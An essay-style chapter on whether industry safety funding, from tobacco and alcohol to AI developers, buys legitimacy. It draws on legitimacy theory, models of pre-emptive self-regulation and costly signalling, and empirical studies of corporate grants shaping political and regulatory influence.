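# Industry safety contributions as a purchase of legitimacy

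## What it means to buy legitimacy with safety money

Companies whose products cause harm often pay for work meant to reduce it. Brewers fund charities that advise people on drinking, bookmakers pay for the treatment of gambling addiction, oil companies pay for climate research, and artificial intelligence (AI) developers pay for AI safety research. Critics and defenders disagree about what the companies get in return. They may get less harm, which they may want out of decency or because injured customers are bad for business. Or they may get public trust and gentler treatment from lawmakers, and be just as willing to pay for a well-publicised programme that did nothing to reduce harm.

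A *safety contribution* is money, credits (free use of a service that the firm normally sells) or staff that a firm gives to reduce harm linked to its own products or industry. The recipient is often a *harm-reduction body*, an organisation whose stated purpose is to reduce the harm done by a product, regardless of who funds the organisation. The definition allows any funder because a charity funded by distillers may or may not publish the same advice as a public agency funded by taxes, so their publications have to be compared.

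### Legitimacy

Critics think the company is buying legitimacy. The sociologist Mark Suchman gave the standard definition in *Managing Legitimacy* (1995), describing it as a "generalized perception or assumption" that an organisation's actions are desirable, proper or appropriate by the norms and beliefs of the society around it. Deephouse, Bundy and colleagues, including Suchman, found in their review *Organizational Legitimacy* (2016) that most research still followed this definition in some way. Their own version leaves out "desirable" because that word blurs legitimacy with reputation. The difference matters for harmful products, since people can dislike a cigarette company and still see nothing odd in a shop selling its cigarettes. From here on, legitimacy means the general belief that a firm's conduct is proper and that it may be left to operate.

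Being seen as legitimate is valuable to an organisation. Deephouse and colleagues mention gamblers who happily buy a state lottery ticket but would never bet with a bookie, even at much better odds. Legitimate organisations are also largely free to run their own affairs without question, while those whose legitimacy is disputed are monitored more closely and have fewer choices.

Suchman sorted legitimacy into three kinds, according to what the belief rests on. Imagine a brewery in a small town.

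- *Pragmatic* legitimacy rests on the audience's self-interest. The parents of a youth football team support the brewery's application for a new licence because the brewery buys the team's shirts.
- *Moral* legitimacy rests on approval. People who gain nothing from the brewery think well of it because it pays for a clinic that treats alcohol dependence.
- *Cognitive* legitimacy rests on familiarity. Nobody in the town has an opinion on whether there should be a brewery, because there has always been one. Reinecke and Bommel describe this kind as a matter of subconscious assumptions.

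Cognitive legitimacy is probably the most valuable of these to the owner. Deephouse and colleagues consider organisations that everyone takes for granted more secure than those that somebody has recently examined and approved. Below both are organisations whose legitimacy people actively debate, followed by those that people want closed or radically reformed. A company whose product visibly injures people tends to fall into the debated group, and the suspicion is that it contributes to safety to buy its way out.

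The sociologist W. Richard Scott wrote in 1995 that legitimacy "is not a commodity to be possessed or exchanged", which is a decent objection to the idea of a purchase. Taken literally, he is right, because the brewery can't buy a belief in somebody else's head. But it can buy things that tend to produce the belief. Deephouse and colleagues note that early researchers documented organisations seeking legitimacy through gifts to charity, shared directors and outside endorsements. The audience decides whether such a gift counts, and it may decide against the giver. A large gift from the brewery to the clinic, for example, also reminds the town why it needs a clinic. Ashforth and Gibbs's *The Double-Edge of Organizational Legitimation* (1990) describes a related risk, "protesting too much", in which an organisation that works too visibly at seeming proper ends up looking manipulative.

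Ashforth and Gibbs also distinguished symbolic management, which changes how people interpret an organisation's acts, from substantive management, which changes the acts themselves. Safety contributions fit neither category well. They provide real money that may fund useful work, but it is typically spent outside the company, while the product, its price and its marketing stay the same.

### Motive, effect and terms

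People arguing about industry money often conflate three questions: why the firm paid (motive), what the money did (effect), and who controls how the recipient uses it and what the recipient may say (terms). The answers can support different conclusions.

Suppose a company rents out electric scooters in a city where riders suffer 400 head injuries a year. The company gives a hospital charity £2 million a year. In an email, its head of public affairs recommends the grant as a way to delay a speed limit that the city council is considering. The charity spends the money on free helmets, which prevent 40 head injuries a year. The grant agreement lets the company see the charity's press releases before they go out, and the charity, which used to campaign for a speed limit, stops mentioning it. The company's motive was political and the terms gave it power over the charity, but the grant still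 prevents 40 head injuries a year.

In another version of the story, the founder's daughter dies in a scooter crash, and the founder gives the same sum out of grief, with no conditions. Nobody could fault the motive or the terms, but the charity spends the money on school talks that don't change how anyone rides.

The effect is also harder to measure than it looks from the helmet count. Suppose that in the original story the speed limit would have prevented 100 injuries a year, and that the charity's silence delayed it by two years. In that time the helmets prevented 80 injuries, but 200 others happened that the speed limit would have prevented. The company can truthfully advertise the 80, although the city is a net 120 injuries worse off. If the helmets keep preventing 40 injuries a year after the limit takes effect, the city needs three more years to break even.

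Nobody can observe the two-year delay, so one has to estimate what the council would have done had the company given nothing. Much of the real-world disagreement is about that estimate. Defenders point to the helmets, which can be counted, while critics are usually talking about the speed limit.

Saying that an industry buys legitimacy with safety money is a claim about its motive and about how the spending affects beliefs and rules. The claim can be true whether or not the safety measures, such as helmets, work.

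### Greenwashing, ethics-washing, safety-washing

People who suspect that a firm is buying legitimacy have a family of words for it, all derived from "whitewash". By the 17th century, "whitewashing" already meant covering up faults with a clean surface. The first of the modern coinages was "greenwash". According to Gatti, Conti and Seele (2025), in *A comprehensive guide to greenwashing phenomena, contexts, and trends*, the American environmentalist Jay Westerveld stopped at a resort in Fiji, where a card in the hotel room asked guests to save the planet by reusing their towels. Westerveld introduced the word in a 1986 essay, which summed up the card's message as "We'll destroy the environment, but make sure you reuse your towel".

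The hotel towel card is an odd founding case for the word "greenwashing", because reusing towels does save water. According to the Encyclopedia of Corporate Social Responsibility's *Greenwashing* entry, Westerveld complained that hotels sold a cost-saving measure as environmental strategy. So the word began as an accusation about the hotels' motive and the damage they left off the card.

Scholars have since defined greenwashing in several ways. By one test in the encyclopedia's entry, an organisation greenwashes if it spends more on promoting itself as green than on being green. Lyon and Montgomery (2015), in *The Means and End of Greenwash*, prefer a wide definition that covers any communication that misleads people into overly positive beliefs about an organisation's environmental performance, practices or products. On their view the misleading need not be deliberate, since readers can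 infer too much even from careful wording. Through what they call the *halo effect*, a firm that does one good thing can get credit for others it never did, as when a shopper learns that its products are organic and assumes that it also runs on renewable energy.

Lyon and Montgomery also describe *decoupling*, where an organisation sets up a structure that has little to do with its daily work, such as an environment department with too few staff and no influence. In a subtler variety, people carry out the promised activity but it doesn't serve the goal, which can happen without anyone lying. Their example is biofuels, which companies adopted to slow global warming but which may not slow it.

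Washing can involve real money, too. In December 2023 the Italian antitrust authority fined the influencer Chiara Ferragni and the baker Balocco over a branded Christmas cake that sold for over nine euros, when the plain one cost about three. Buyers believed the extra would go to a children's cancer ward. Gatti and colleagues, who call the affair "charitywashing", report that Balocco had made a single fixed donation that did not depend on sales, and that Ferragni received a fee of more than a million euros. The hospital got its donation, but the fee was far larger, so the campaign fails the spending test.

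*Ethics-washing* carries the accusation over to principles. Scholars of technology were using the word by 2020, mostly about AI companies. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, apply it where ethics becomes "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint": the firm publishes its values, and product roadmaps and release dates go on settling what it does. An example from Elsayed (2026), in *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy*, is an ethics pledge with no policy, board or audits behind it. (Elsayed's main subject, *AI washing*, is a different thing again, namely exaggerating how much AI a product contains.)

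*Safety-washing* is the newest of the three terms. Writers worried about catastrophic risks from AI began using it on online forums in 2022, by explicit analogy with greenwashing. From here on, it means presenting activity as safety work to gain trust or avoid rules when the activity does little to reduce the risk. Neither a sincere project that fails nor a cynical one that works qualifies. The invented scooter company did a good deal wrong, but its helmets are not safety-washing under this definition.

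The three words also differ in how easily outsiders can check the charge. They can often test a green claim against tonnes of carbon or litres of water, and they can at least ask whether an ethics pledge ever stopped a product. But AI safety researchers disagree about which work reduces the risk, so people can easily use "safety-washing" to attack anyone who backs a different approach. A company that trains its chatbot not to insult people might be avoiding the harder problem, or might sincerely think that this *is* the problem. That ambiguity is a good reason to ask separately about motive, effect and terms before calling something safety-washing.

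### What counts as evidence

Internal documents are the best evidence of motive, but they are rarely available. No general law makes a private company publish the emails in which its managers discuss a grant. Freedom-of-information laws reach mainly public bodies, so they can expose a company's letter to a ministry but not the internal memo behind it. Lawsuits are the main exception, because a court can order a company to hand over its files, though many cases settle before anything becomes public. As a result, researchers know most about the industries that lost in court, and it's hard to tell whether the others behave better or have just kept their documents private. A memo can also mislead, since a public affairs manager who wants a budget for the helmets will naturally describe them as political protection, whatever the board's reasons for funding them.

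In interviews for *Power and Other Commercial Determinants of Health*, a study of the Australian food, alcohol and gambling industries, participants also described responsibility programmes as important for keeping the industries' "social licence to operate", meaning their legitimacy. One industry representative complained that companies count the jobs and community money they provide but put no figure on the destruction they cause. This admission is useful, though people choose their words for an interviewer.

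Far more of the literature studies what companies say in public. In *The illusion of righteousness*, Yoon and Lam (2013) examined the websites of three multinational alcohol companies, along with social media and press reports, to see how responsibility campaigns served the companies' political strategies. Researchers can also compare a funded charity's advice with that of an independent body, or count words. Wilfley and colleagues counted words on OpenAI's website. Of 424 articles published there up to July 2025, only 16 used any form of the word "ethics". In 2024 alone, the articles mentioned safety 687 times and ethics 7 times. Of 52 research articles that OpenAI had tagged "Ethics & Safety", 7 used the word "ethics" in the body. These counts are solid evidence of how the company frames the subject but weak evidence of its conduct, since a firm could do careful work on fairness and file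 all of it under safety.

Acuti, Bellucci and Manetti (2023), in *Preventive and Remedial Actions in Corporate Reporting Among "Addiction Industries"*, analysed the reports of listed tobacco, alcohol and gambling companies, then ran an experiment on how people react to different kinds of responsibility work. Participants found it less hypocritical, and more effective, when a company tried to prevent harm than when it paid to repair it. They also tended to withdraw legitimacy from companies they saw as hypocritical. The experiment measured how effective the work seemed, so a company seeking legitimacy has a reason to favour prevention whether or not it helps more people than treatment.

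Statistical studies of giving look for patterns across many firms, such as whether grants tend to go to places whose politicians matter to the donor. They can reveal a motive that no single company would admit to, but they can't prove that it lay behind any particular grant. Outcome tests compare people whom a programme reached with similar people whom it didn't, and only these tests show whether harm fell. A firm that mainly wants the credit has little reason to commission one, since it already has the credit and the test might find no effect.

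The kinds of evidence available differ by industry. Tobacco companies paid for campaigns telling teenagers not to smoke, and American lawsuits later made public the files in which managers discussed their reasons. Alcohol producers fund charities that publish health information, which researchers can compare with independent advice. Oil and gas companies finance climate projects and university research on energy. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, created and funds the Oversight Board, which reviews its decisions about what users may post. British gambling companies chose how much to give for treatment and research until a law replaced their donations with a compulsory levy. AI developers now pay for safety research and defences against misuse of their models while also spending money on politics, and very few of their internal documents are public.

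## When paying for safety work is worth it to the firm

A company that cares only about profit can still have good reason to give to a safety charity, and the arithmetic is short. Let *L* be the money the firm loses if a binding rule passes, such as a speed limit on its scooters. Let *q0* be the chance that the rule passes if the firm gives nothing, and *q1* the chance if it makes a gift of size *g*. The gift then cuts the firm's expected loss by (q0 − q1)L. Call every other benefit *B*, which might include easier recruitment or gentler treatment after a scandal. The gift is worth making when

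(q0 − q1)L + B > g

In a hypothetical case, a rule would cost the firm $5 billion, and a gift would lower the chance of the rule from 40% to 37%. The gift reduces the expected loss from $2 billion to $1.85 billion, so the firm should be willing to donate up to $150 million even if B is zero. A donation of that size therefore doesn't show that the firm has a conscience, since a firm without one would make it too.

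A smaller gift of $20 million pays for itself if it lowers the chance of the rule passing from 40% to 39.6%. Nobody, including the firm, could detect a change that small, so q0 and q1 are the managers' guesses. Delaying the rule also saves money. If the rule would cost $500 million a year, a two-year delay saves $1 billion even if the rule eventually passes.

A large enough gift can be evidence about the firm's motive. A $600 million gift would pay for itself only if it lowered the chance of the rule by 12 percentage points. That is a lot to expect from charity, so the firm may have another motive. The gift's size matters relative to L, the rule's cost to the firm. Outsiders can sometimes estimate L because firms often announce what a proposed rule would cost them, though a firm fighting a rule has every reason to exaggerate.

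The rule would usually affect the firm's competitors too, so each firm would prefer that somebody else pay to prevent it. This may be one reason companies often fund safety work through a joint industry body.

### Voluntary action that forestalls a law

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether voluntary action by companies reduces support for strict rules among voters, environmental activists and government officials. They asked people about strict measures, such as a ban on plastic food packaging, then described a voluntary programme by the companies and asked again. The programmes required containers with either 70% or 30% recycled content, and either all of the companies took part or only half. Fairly modest programmes reduced support for strict rules in all three groups, most of all when the whole industry joined.

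Malhotra (2019) also simulated political contests, in which the side that wanted regulation dominated in 68% of cases when companies did nothing, 16% when all of them adopted a shallow programme, and 4% when all of them adopted a deep one. If those percentages are taken, rather crudely, as the chance of a rule that would cost the industry $5 billion, the shallow programme is worth up to $2.6 billion to the industry, and the deep one only $600 million more. An industry would therefore have little political reason to aim for 70% recycled content if 30% were enough.

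These are opinions about hypothetical programmes in which companies changed their own packaging. Paying a charity might change opinions less. Studies of actual grants and politicians come later.

Economists call voluntary action that makes a binding rule less likely *pre-emption of regulation*. (In American law, pre-emption means a federal rule overriding state rules.) In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) argued that this kind of voluntary action can leave everybody better off, though it sounds like a trick on the public. They reasoned that campaigning for a law takes time and money, so a firm can prevent the campaign by voluntarily offering enough that the remaining gains from a law aren't worth campaigning for.

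In an invented case, a chemical plant emits 100 tonnes of a harmful pollutant near a town, and removing each tonne is worth $100,000 to the residents. A law removing all of it would be worth $10 million to them, but getting the law passed would cost them $4 million.

- If the plant does nothing, the residents campaign and end up $6 million better off.
- If the plant voluntarily removes 60 tonnes, the residents are already $6 million better off. A campaign would bring them another $4 million and cost them $4 million, so they don't bother.

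The residents do equally well either way. The plant saves the cost of removing the last 40 tonnes, plus whatever it would have spent on fighting the law. If campaigning cost only $1 million, the plant would have to remove 90 tonnes. If it cost more than $10 million, nobody would campaign and the plant would have no political reason to remove anything. Maxwell and colleagues also found, in American data, that firms cut their toxic chemical releases more where the threat of regulation was greater, as measured by membership of conservation groups.

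The happy result depends on some conditions, and the example shows how the residents can lose.

- *They may not know what the plant did.* If they believe that it removed 60 tonnes when it removed 20, they stay at home with $2 million instead of $6 million. Dana and Nadler, in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, likewise make the benefits depend on a genuine initiative and not greenwashing.
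- *The plant may make campaigning harder.* Say it funds the local group that would have organised the campaign, the group loses interest, and the cost of campaigning rises from $4 million to $9 million. Now the plant can buy peace by removing 10 tonnes, and the residents are left with $1 million.
- *Other people may breathe the same air.* A village downwind that has no part in the campaign would have had all 100 tonnes removed under the law, and now gets 60.

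A plant can ease political pressure by cutting its emissions, but it can also get the same relief for almost nothing, without cutting them, by paying the people who would otherwise campaign against it.

Egorov and Harstad's *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (2017) finds that self-regulation reduces the state's administrative costs but also leads to delays. Firms can profit from bad rules as well as from the absence of good ones. De Bettignies and Robinson describe firms that lobby for inefficient rules and then benefit from being "good citizens" in spite of them.

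### Gifts as evidence of commitment

The public can't see whether a firm is committed to safety, so it has to judge by what the firm does. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) models the same problem in hiring, where an employer can't tell good workers from weak ones. Good workers are worth 2 to the employer and weak ones 1. Education doesn't make either kind better at the job, but each unit costs a weak worker 1 and a good worker 0.5. The employer offers a wage of 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and a wage of 1 to everyone else. A weak worker who got 1.5 units would be left with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the 1 they get without studying, so they don't study. A good worker who does the same is left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so they do study. The employer is therefore right to assume that workers who meet the threshold are good, and this would hold for any threshold between 1 and 2.

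A *costly signal* is an act of this kind, one that reveals commitment because an uncommitted firm would find it too expensive to copy. Let *V* be what a firm gains when people believe it is committed, which is roughly the left-hand side of the gift inequality. The signal works only if it costs an uncommitted firm more than V and a committed firm less. With V at $150 million and some invented costs:

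| Act | Cost to an uncommitted firm | Cost to a committed firm | Who does it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donate $100 million | $100 million | $100 million | Both |
| Donate $200 million | $200 million | $200 million | Neither |
| Give an outside board a veto over new products | $400 million | $50 million | Only the committed firm |

A donation of any size costs both firms the same amount, so it can't show which one is committed to safety. The board's veto can, because its cost depends on what the firm was planning to do. The uncommitted firm loses the profits on dangerous products that the board blocks, while the committed firm wasn't going to sell them and loses only a little to delays and mistaken vetoes. But if a firm can dismiss its board at will, the uncommitted firm's $400 million loss shrinks to almost nothing, and the veto distinguishes the firms no better than a donation does.

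A decent objection to the rows about cash is that a committed firm presumably values the good its money does. If it values the work that $200 million pays for at $80 million, its net cost is $120 million, so it will donate in some cases where an uncommitted firm won't. Cash can therefore work as a signal, provided that the sum exceeds V and the firm directs it to work it values. But V may be billions of dollars in a rich industry, and outsiders can only guess at it.

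Spence also found stable outcomes in which everyone acquires the signal and the employer learns nothing from it. If half the workers are good and the education threshold is only 0.4 units, everyone studies, because anyone who didn't would look like a weak worker. Similarly, if every firm in an industry funds a charity, observers could easily learn nothing about the firms from their donations.

Political scientists classify costly signals by when the sender bears the cost and whether that cost depends on the sender's later conduct. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, distinguishes four kinds, which a firm might use as follows.

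- *Sunk costs* fall at once, whatever happens later. A one-off donation is an example.
- *Instalment costs* fall later, on a fixed schedule, as in a ten-year funding contract. If the firm can stop paying, the promise needs something else to back it up.
- *Tied-hands costs* fall only if the firm breaks its word, such as the embarrassment of abandoning a public pledge.
- *Reducible costs* fall at once, but the firm can recover them by keeping its word. It might put down a deposit that it gets back if an independent audit finds fewer injuries.

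In Quek's experiments, the first three kinds of cost made a sender more credible only when they were high, while reducible costs helped even when low. Quek studied signals between states, so it's a guess that the public would judge companies the same way.

CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, applied the same four kinds to AI and counted public commitments to test models as tying hands. But such commitments may not bind a company tightly. The Next Web reports that in 2026 the AI developer Anthropic rewrote its safety pledge to commit only to matching competitors' safety efforts. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. In April the company announced that its Mythos model was too powerful for public release. Holding back a finished product costs sales, so it is better evidence of commitment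 than a pledge the company can rewrite, although the company presumably also benefited from the publicity about the model's power.

A firm can also remove its option to go back on its word. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which is about how the United States might reassure rival states, calls such acts *foreclosure guarantees*. The nearest equivalent for a company is a law, since the company can't repeal it when priorities change. Supporting a law may therefore be a good signal, depending on the law. An analysis from Fudan University notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pointed to the company's support for AI transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois, and interprets this as presenting early compliance to investors as an advantage. A firm gives up little by supporting a rule it already meets, and the rule may burden competitors. Such support is fair evidence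 that the firm meets the rule, but much weaker evidence that it would accept a stricter one.

### Ordinary commercial reasons

So far the firm has been buying beliefs. It may also spend on safety because accidents are expensive, as any airline knows.

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes when safety spending is worthwhile for firms that sell or use AI. In its model, one provider rents a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The chatbot sometimes gives bad legal advice about cancellations, and the agency is fined or loses reputation. Both the provider and the agencies can buy extra safety training. Each additional training example helps less than the one before, so an agency buys examples until the next one costs as much as it saves.

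Suppose, with invented numbers, that each training example costs $10 and an agency's accident losses are $1 billion divided by the number of examples. Even if the agency doesn't care about safety or want to look good, it does best with 10,000 examples, spending $100,000 on training and losing another $100,000 to accidents. If the losses per accident quadruple, perhaps because a regulator raises the fines, the best number doubles to 20,000.

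Tsoy finds that competition generally makes the agencies invest more than would maximise the industry's total profits. The provider may invest too little, because it has to share the gains from a safer model when it negotiates fees with its customers. The customers might together be willing to pay for more safety, but they negotiate separately and don't raise the money. Minimum safety standards raise investment in Tsoy's model, though very strict ones might drive the provider out of the market. By contrast, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) uses a different model and finds that a weak rule applying only to the businesses that adapt the AI can make the final product less safe. Tsoy attributes the difference to that model's simpler costs and its lack of direct competition and bargaining.

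The commercial motive has limits. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and the agencies count only the harm that comes back to them as a cost. If a chatbot helps a fraudster rob a stranger who never finds out which company's software was involved, the company loses nothing. The motive also depends on customers noticing that a product is unsafe. In the *Trust or Check?* (2026) model, developers drift towards unsafe products when checking is burdensome for users or punishment is weak, and users sometimes keep using those products.

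The commercial and political motives can also conflict. Fines add to the cost of an accident, so a gift that persuades lawmakers to keep fines low also gives the firm less reason to make its own product safe. In the example above, if the agency lost a quarter as much per accident, it would buy half as much training.

Accident costs explain a firm's spending on the safety of its own product better than they explain its gifts to outsiders. A bookmaker that pays for an addiction clinic doesn't make its betting app any safer. But a disaster at one firm can frighten customers away from its competitors too, which gives each firm a commercial reason to pay for defences that protect everybody. Since competitors would be protected without paying, each firm will tend to give less than the industry would want.

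## Charitable grants as political influence

The gift inequality depends on how much a gift lowers the chance of a rule, which nobody can observe. But outsiders can see where and when a company gives, at least in the United States, where corporate foundations must list their grants on public tax forms. Members of Congress also change committees often enough for economists to check whether grants change along with committee assignments.

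### Grants that follow committee seats

*Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) uses tax records from 1998 to 2014 to compare grants from 324 foundations belonging to the largest US companies with donations from the same companies' *political action committees* (PACs), registered funds that give money to election campaigns. The average foundation gave nearly $6 million a year to about 125 recipients. The law caps PAC donations and requires their public disclosure as political money, but grants have no such cap, and the tax form doesn't link them to a politician.

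Politicians care about grants because they like to take credit for good works in their districts. Some also have personal ties to the charities. In 2010 the Walmart Foundation gave $6,000 to a charity that Congressman Joe Baca's family had set up. Baca sat on the Financial Services Committee, and Walmart was lobbying over credit card fees at the time. A single case could be a coincidence, so Bertrand and colleagues looked for a pattern in three ways.

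- *Committee seats.* They identified the issues on which each company spent most on lobbying, then counted how many of these came before committees on which a district's representative sat. When that count rose by 10%, the company's PAC donations to the representative rose by about 6.4%, and its foundation's grants to charities in the district rose by 0.4%. They compared the same company and district at different times, so a bank's habit of giving in New York, where many of its staff live, can't explain the result.
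- *Departures.* When a representative leaves Congress, a newcomer with less valuable committee seats takes over. Grants to the district fell by roughly 5% to 7% at that point and PAC donations by about a quarter. Both then recovered as the newcomer gained rank.
- *Board memberships.* Members of Congress must declare the positions they hold at non-profit organisations. Non-profits with such a connection received grants from about five of the foundations on average, and other non-profits from 0.08. That gap proves little, since a famous charity attracts both politicians and donors. But the same company was also more likely to support the same charity in years when the charity's politician dealt with the company's issues. Each additional issue raised the chance of a grant by about 3.5%, from a base of only 0.43% a year.

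The similarity to PAC donations is persuasive because it's hard to think of a charitable reason for a foundation to start funding a district's schools just as its representative joins a committee useful to the company. But when Bertrand and colleagues analysed individual charities instead of whole districts, with the strictest controls, the district effect was no longer statistically significant, while the effect of board memberships remained. They argue that a company may support different charities in a district from year to year, which would hide the pattern at that level.

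Grants for education and social services followed committee seats most closely. Grants for health and the environment, where many harm-reduction bodies work, showed no detectable response. A distiller that funds an alcohol charity may have political reasons, but pleasing the local representative is probably not the main one.

### Where the 6.3% comes from

Bertrand and colleagues estimate that 6.3% of corporate charitable giving is politically motivated. They used a model that combines how charitable giving and PAC contributions respond to legislators' committee seats, and did not classify individual grants as political or not.

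Suppose a foundation gives $1 million a year to charities in one district. Some of this is political, and the rest would go there no matter who represented the district. The representative then joins new committees, the count of relevant issues rises by 10%, and the foundation's grants rise by 0.4%, or $4,000. The company's PAC donations rise by 6.37%. If the political part of the grants also rises by 6.37%, it must have been about $63,000 to begin with, since 6.37% of $63,000 is $4,000. That is 6.3% of the million. More generally, the political share is the ratio of the two responses:

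0.040 / 0.637 = 6.3%

The calculation assumes that all PAC money is political, which few people would dispute, and that non-political giving does not respond to committee seats. It also assumes that a committee seat makes political grants and PAC donations more useful to the company in the same proportion, so that a company spending sensibly on both would increase both by the same percentage.

The last assumption is the weakest. PAC money goes directly to the politician's campaign, while a grant helps only if voters notice it and credit the politician. If a committee seat increases the usefulness of PAC money twice as much as that of grants, the political share doubles to 12.6%. If it instead increases the usefulness of grants twice as much, the share halves. Looser statistical controls give 15.9%. The published margin of error, 2.7% to 10.4%, covers only uncertainty in the data, not uncertainty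 about the model.

Bertrand and colleagues applied the 6.3% share to the $18 billion that US companies gave to charity in 2014 and got $1.13 billion, about 2.5 times what PACs gave to candidates in a year and 35% of federal lobbying expenditure. But corporate foundations supplied only about $5.5 billion of the $18 billion. Companies gave the rest directly, and they don't have to disclose who received it. Applying the share to foundation money alone gives about $350 million, less than the $464 million a year from PACs. The headline comparison therefore holds only if direct giving is roughly as political as foundation giving. Direct giving could easily be more political, since a company that wants to hide a favour has good reason to avoid its foundation, but nobody has the data.

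In an earlier working paper with the same title, Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2018) used the same method and put the political share at 7.1%, based on responses of 0.053 and 0.742. The published version uses stricter controls, and the data evidently changed too, because average donations per district are different. The difference between the published 6.3% and the earlier 7.1% is small compared with the margin of error.

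The other 93.7% of giving is the part that doesn't move with committee seats. It includes gifts with no political purpose, but also steady annual grants that keep a mayor friendly and donations meant to impress a regulator. It would also include a safety contribution that delays a law by making a whole industry look responsible. So the estimate is a poor guide to how much corporate giving buys legitimacy in general. The 6.3% also doesn't show that politicians did anything in return, because the study didn't measure what companies received.

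### Grants and comments to regulators

Companies also want things from regulators, who don't run for election and so don't need the publicity of a charity event. US federal agencies must publish a proposed rule and consider public comments on it. They publish a discussion of the arguments in those comments with the final rule. An agency naturally distrusts a bank's complaints about a banking rule, but it may pay more attention if a housing charity makes the same complaint.

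*Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021) matched foundation grants with comments from 2003 to 2016. Its sample had 892 companies and about 11,000 non-profits that had received a corporate grant and commented at least once.

A given company and non-profit comment on the same rule in only 0.175% of cases a year. The chance was 76% higher when the company had made a grant to the non-profit in the same year or the year before, and 46% higher with the strictest controls. These estimates compare each pair with itself over time. Grants made the year after a comment showed no such link. For about a tenth of the average company's comments, a recent recipient of its grants also commented on the same rule.

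Bertrand and colleagues then used software to measure how similar the comments were, based on the words in them, with rare words given more weight. In one example, Bank of America gave $150,000 in 2010 to the Greenlining Institute, which works for better access to housing and credit for poor and minority families. The following year, both objected to a rule that would have made lenders keep part of the risk on mortgages. The bank warned that some borrowers would be unable to get a loan, and the institute warned that large down payments would shut out first-time buyers. The researchers don't allege any deception here, and a housing charity could easily hold that view without a grant.

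Across the whole sample, comments from a company and a recent recipient of its grants were more alike than other pairs, but only by 4.7% of a standard deviation (the typical spread in likeness between pairs). Similar words can carry opposite messages, so a second test compared the tone of the comments by counting negative words. Recipients were no more likely than other non-profits to take the opposite tone to their donor, but recent grants didn't bring the tones closer together either, so the test doesn't show growing agreement.

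When a recent recipient of a company's grants also commented on a proposed rule, the agency's discussion of the final rule was closer to the company's comment, by 16% of a standard deviation. Among agencies that usually name commenters, the company's name also appeared about a third more often. Controlling for the company's lobbying spending barely changed these results. However, they concern the agency's discussion, not the legal text, and an agency can discuss an argument at length before rejecting it. The results are good evidence that the company got more attention, but weaker evidence that it got a better rule.

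### What tobacco managers wrote

In *Corporate philanthropy, lobbying, and public health policy*, Tesler and Malone (2008) studied Philip Morris files, made public by lawsuits, on the company's charitable giving during PM21, a campaign to remake its image. They found that the company explicitly linked its philanthropy to government affairs, the business term for lobbying.

Fooks and Gilmore (2013), in *Corporate Philanthropy, Political Influence, and Health Policy*, examined 459 documents about British American Tobacco (BAT), which describe how donations were supposed to give the company access to officials. BAT would fund a cause that the government already cared about, which gave managers a reason to meet officials. A consultant promised that such projects would build "platforms for dialogue" with rule-makers, and repeated contact was then supposed to create trust. A minister who refuses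 to discuss cigarette taxes with a tobacco company may be happy to discuss a new school. BAT paid for urban regeneration and technical colleges in Britain partly because this brought it closer to the government. It also funded scholarships abroad, expecting some of the students to become national leaders.

BAT supported the Beijing Liver Foundation, which worked on hepatitis, in the hope of diverting public attention from smoking to liver disease. In Bangladesh, the head of BAT's subsidiary told the tax authority in 1994 that if a tax increase stayed in place, the company would have no cash for much of its charitable work.

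These files are much better evidence of motive than of effect, and Fooks and Gilmore acknowledge that they rarely show what came of a gift. The same consultant concluded in the late 1990s that BAT's giving had been disjointed and had done little for its reputation. Tobacco companies also had unusual trouble getting meetings, so other industries may not need charity as much to get them. The practice seems to have continued, at least in tobacco. *Tobacco industry corporate social responsibility activities and other interference* (Mengesha, Brolan and Gartner, 2023) reports that Ethiopia's main cigarette manufacturer funded postgraduate scholarships after the country passed strict tobacco laws in 2019 and 2020.

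### Do grants change what recipients say?

The findings in *Hall of Mirrors* have two possible explanations. Non-profits may change their comments in return for money, or companies may find non-profits that already agree with them and pay for the staff time to write a comment. Bertrand and colleagues call the first "comments for sale" and the second "facilitation".

The timing of the grants doesn't show whether companies are buying non-profits' opinions. A company knows which rules are coming and can look for allies on each one, so an honest non-profit would also receive its grant shortly before commenting. A better test is whether a non-profit's comments resemble the company's more after a grant than at other times. They do, by 6.1% of a standard deviation, or by 3.2% within a narrow group of similar companies, non-profits and agencies. Both results are significant only at the 10% level,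 meaning that chance alone would produce a result this strong up to one time in ten. They are therefore weak evidence that companies buy opinions on a large scale.

Individual cases are stronger evidence that it happens. Bertrand and colleagues collected a number of them from journalists, court files and campaign groups:

- The Florida branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, received $225,000 from the utility Florida Power and Light. It then sent the state regulator comments copied word for word from the company's lobbying materials. Its director later said it was clear that the money depended on supporting the utilities' position.
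- A professional body for children's dentists described soft drinks as a significant factor in tooth decay. After a $1 million gift from the Coca-Cola Foundation, it called the evidence unclear.
- Save the Children campaigned for taxes on sugary drinks, received more than $5 million from Coca-Cola and PepsiCo in 2009, and dropped the campaign in 2010.

Donors don't always give to organizations that already agree with them. Fooks and Gilmore describe how doctors from the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia told the city council about the dangers of sugary drinks while it was considering a tax on them. The drinks industry's trade association later gave the hospital $10 million. Cases like these come to light because they look bad, so they don't establish how common the practice is. From the statistical evidence and the cases together, I think donors' preference for recipients who already agree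 with them explains much of the statistical pattern, and some recipients also change their position for money.

Grants can mislead a regulator without changing any charity's mind, because they affect which charities comment. Suppose ten charities support a proposed rule and ten oppose it, but only three on each side can afford to write a comment. Without grants, the agency receives three comments in favour and three against. If a company pays for all ten opponents to comment, the agency receives three in favour and ten against. Every comment is sincere, but an agency that doesn't know about the grants will conclude that most charities dislike the rule.

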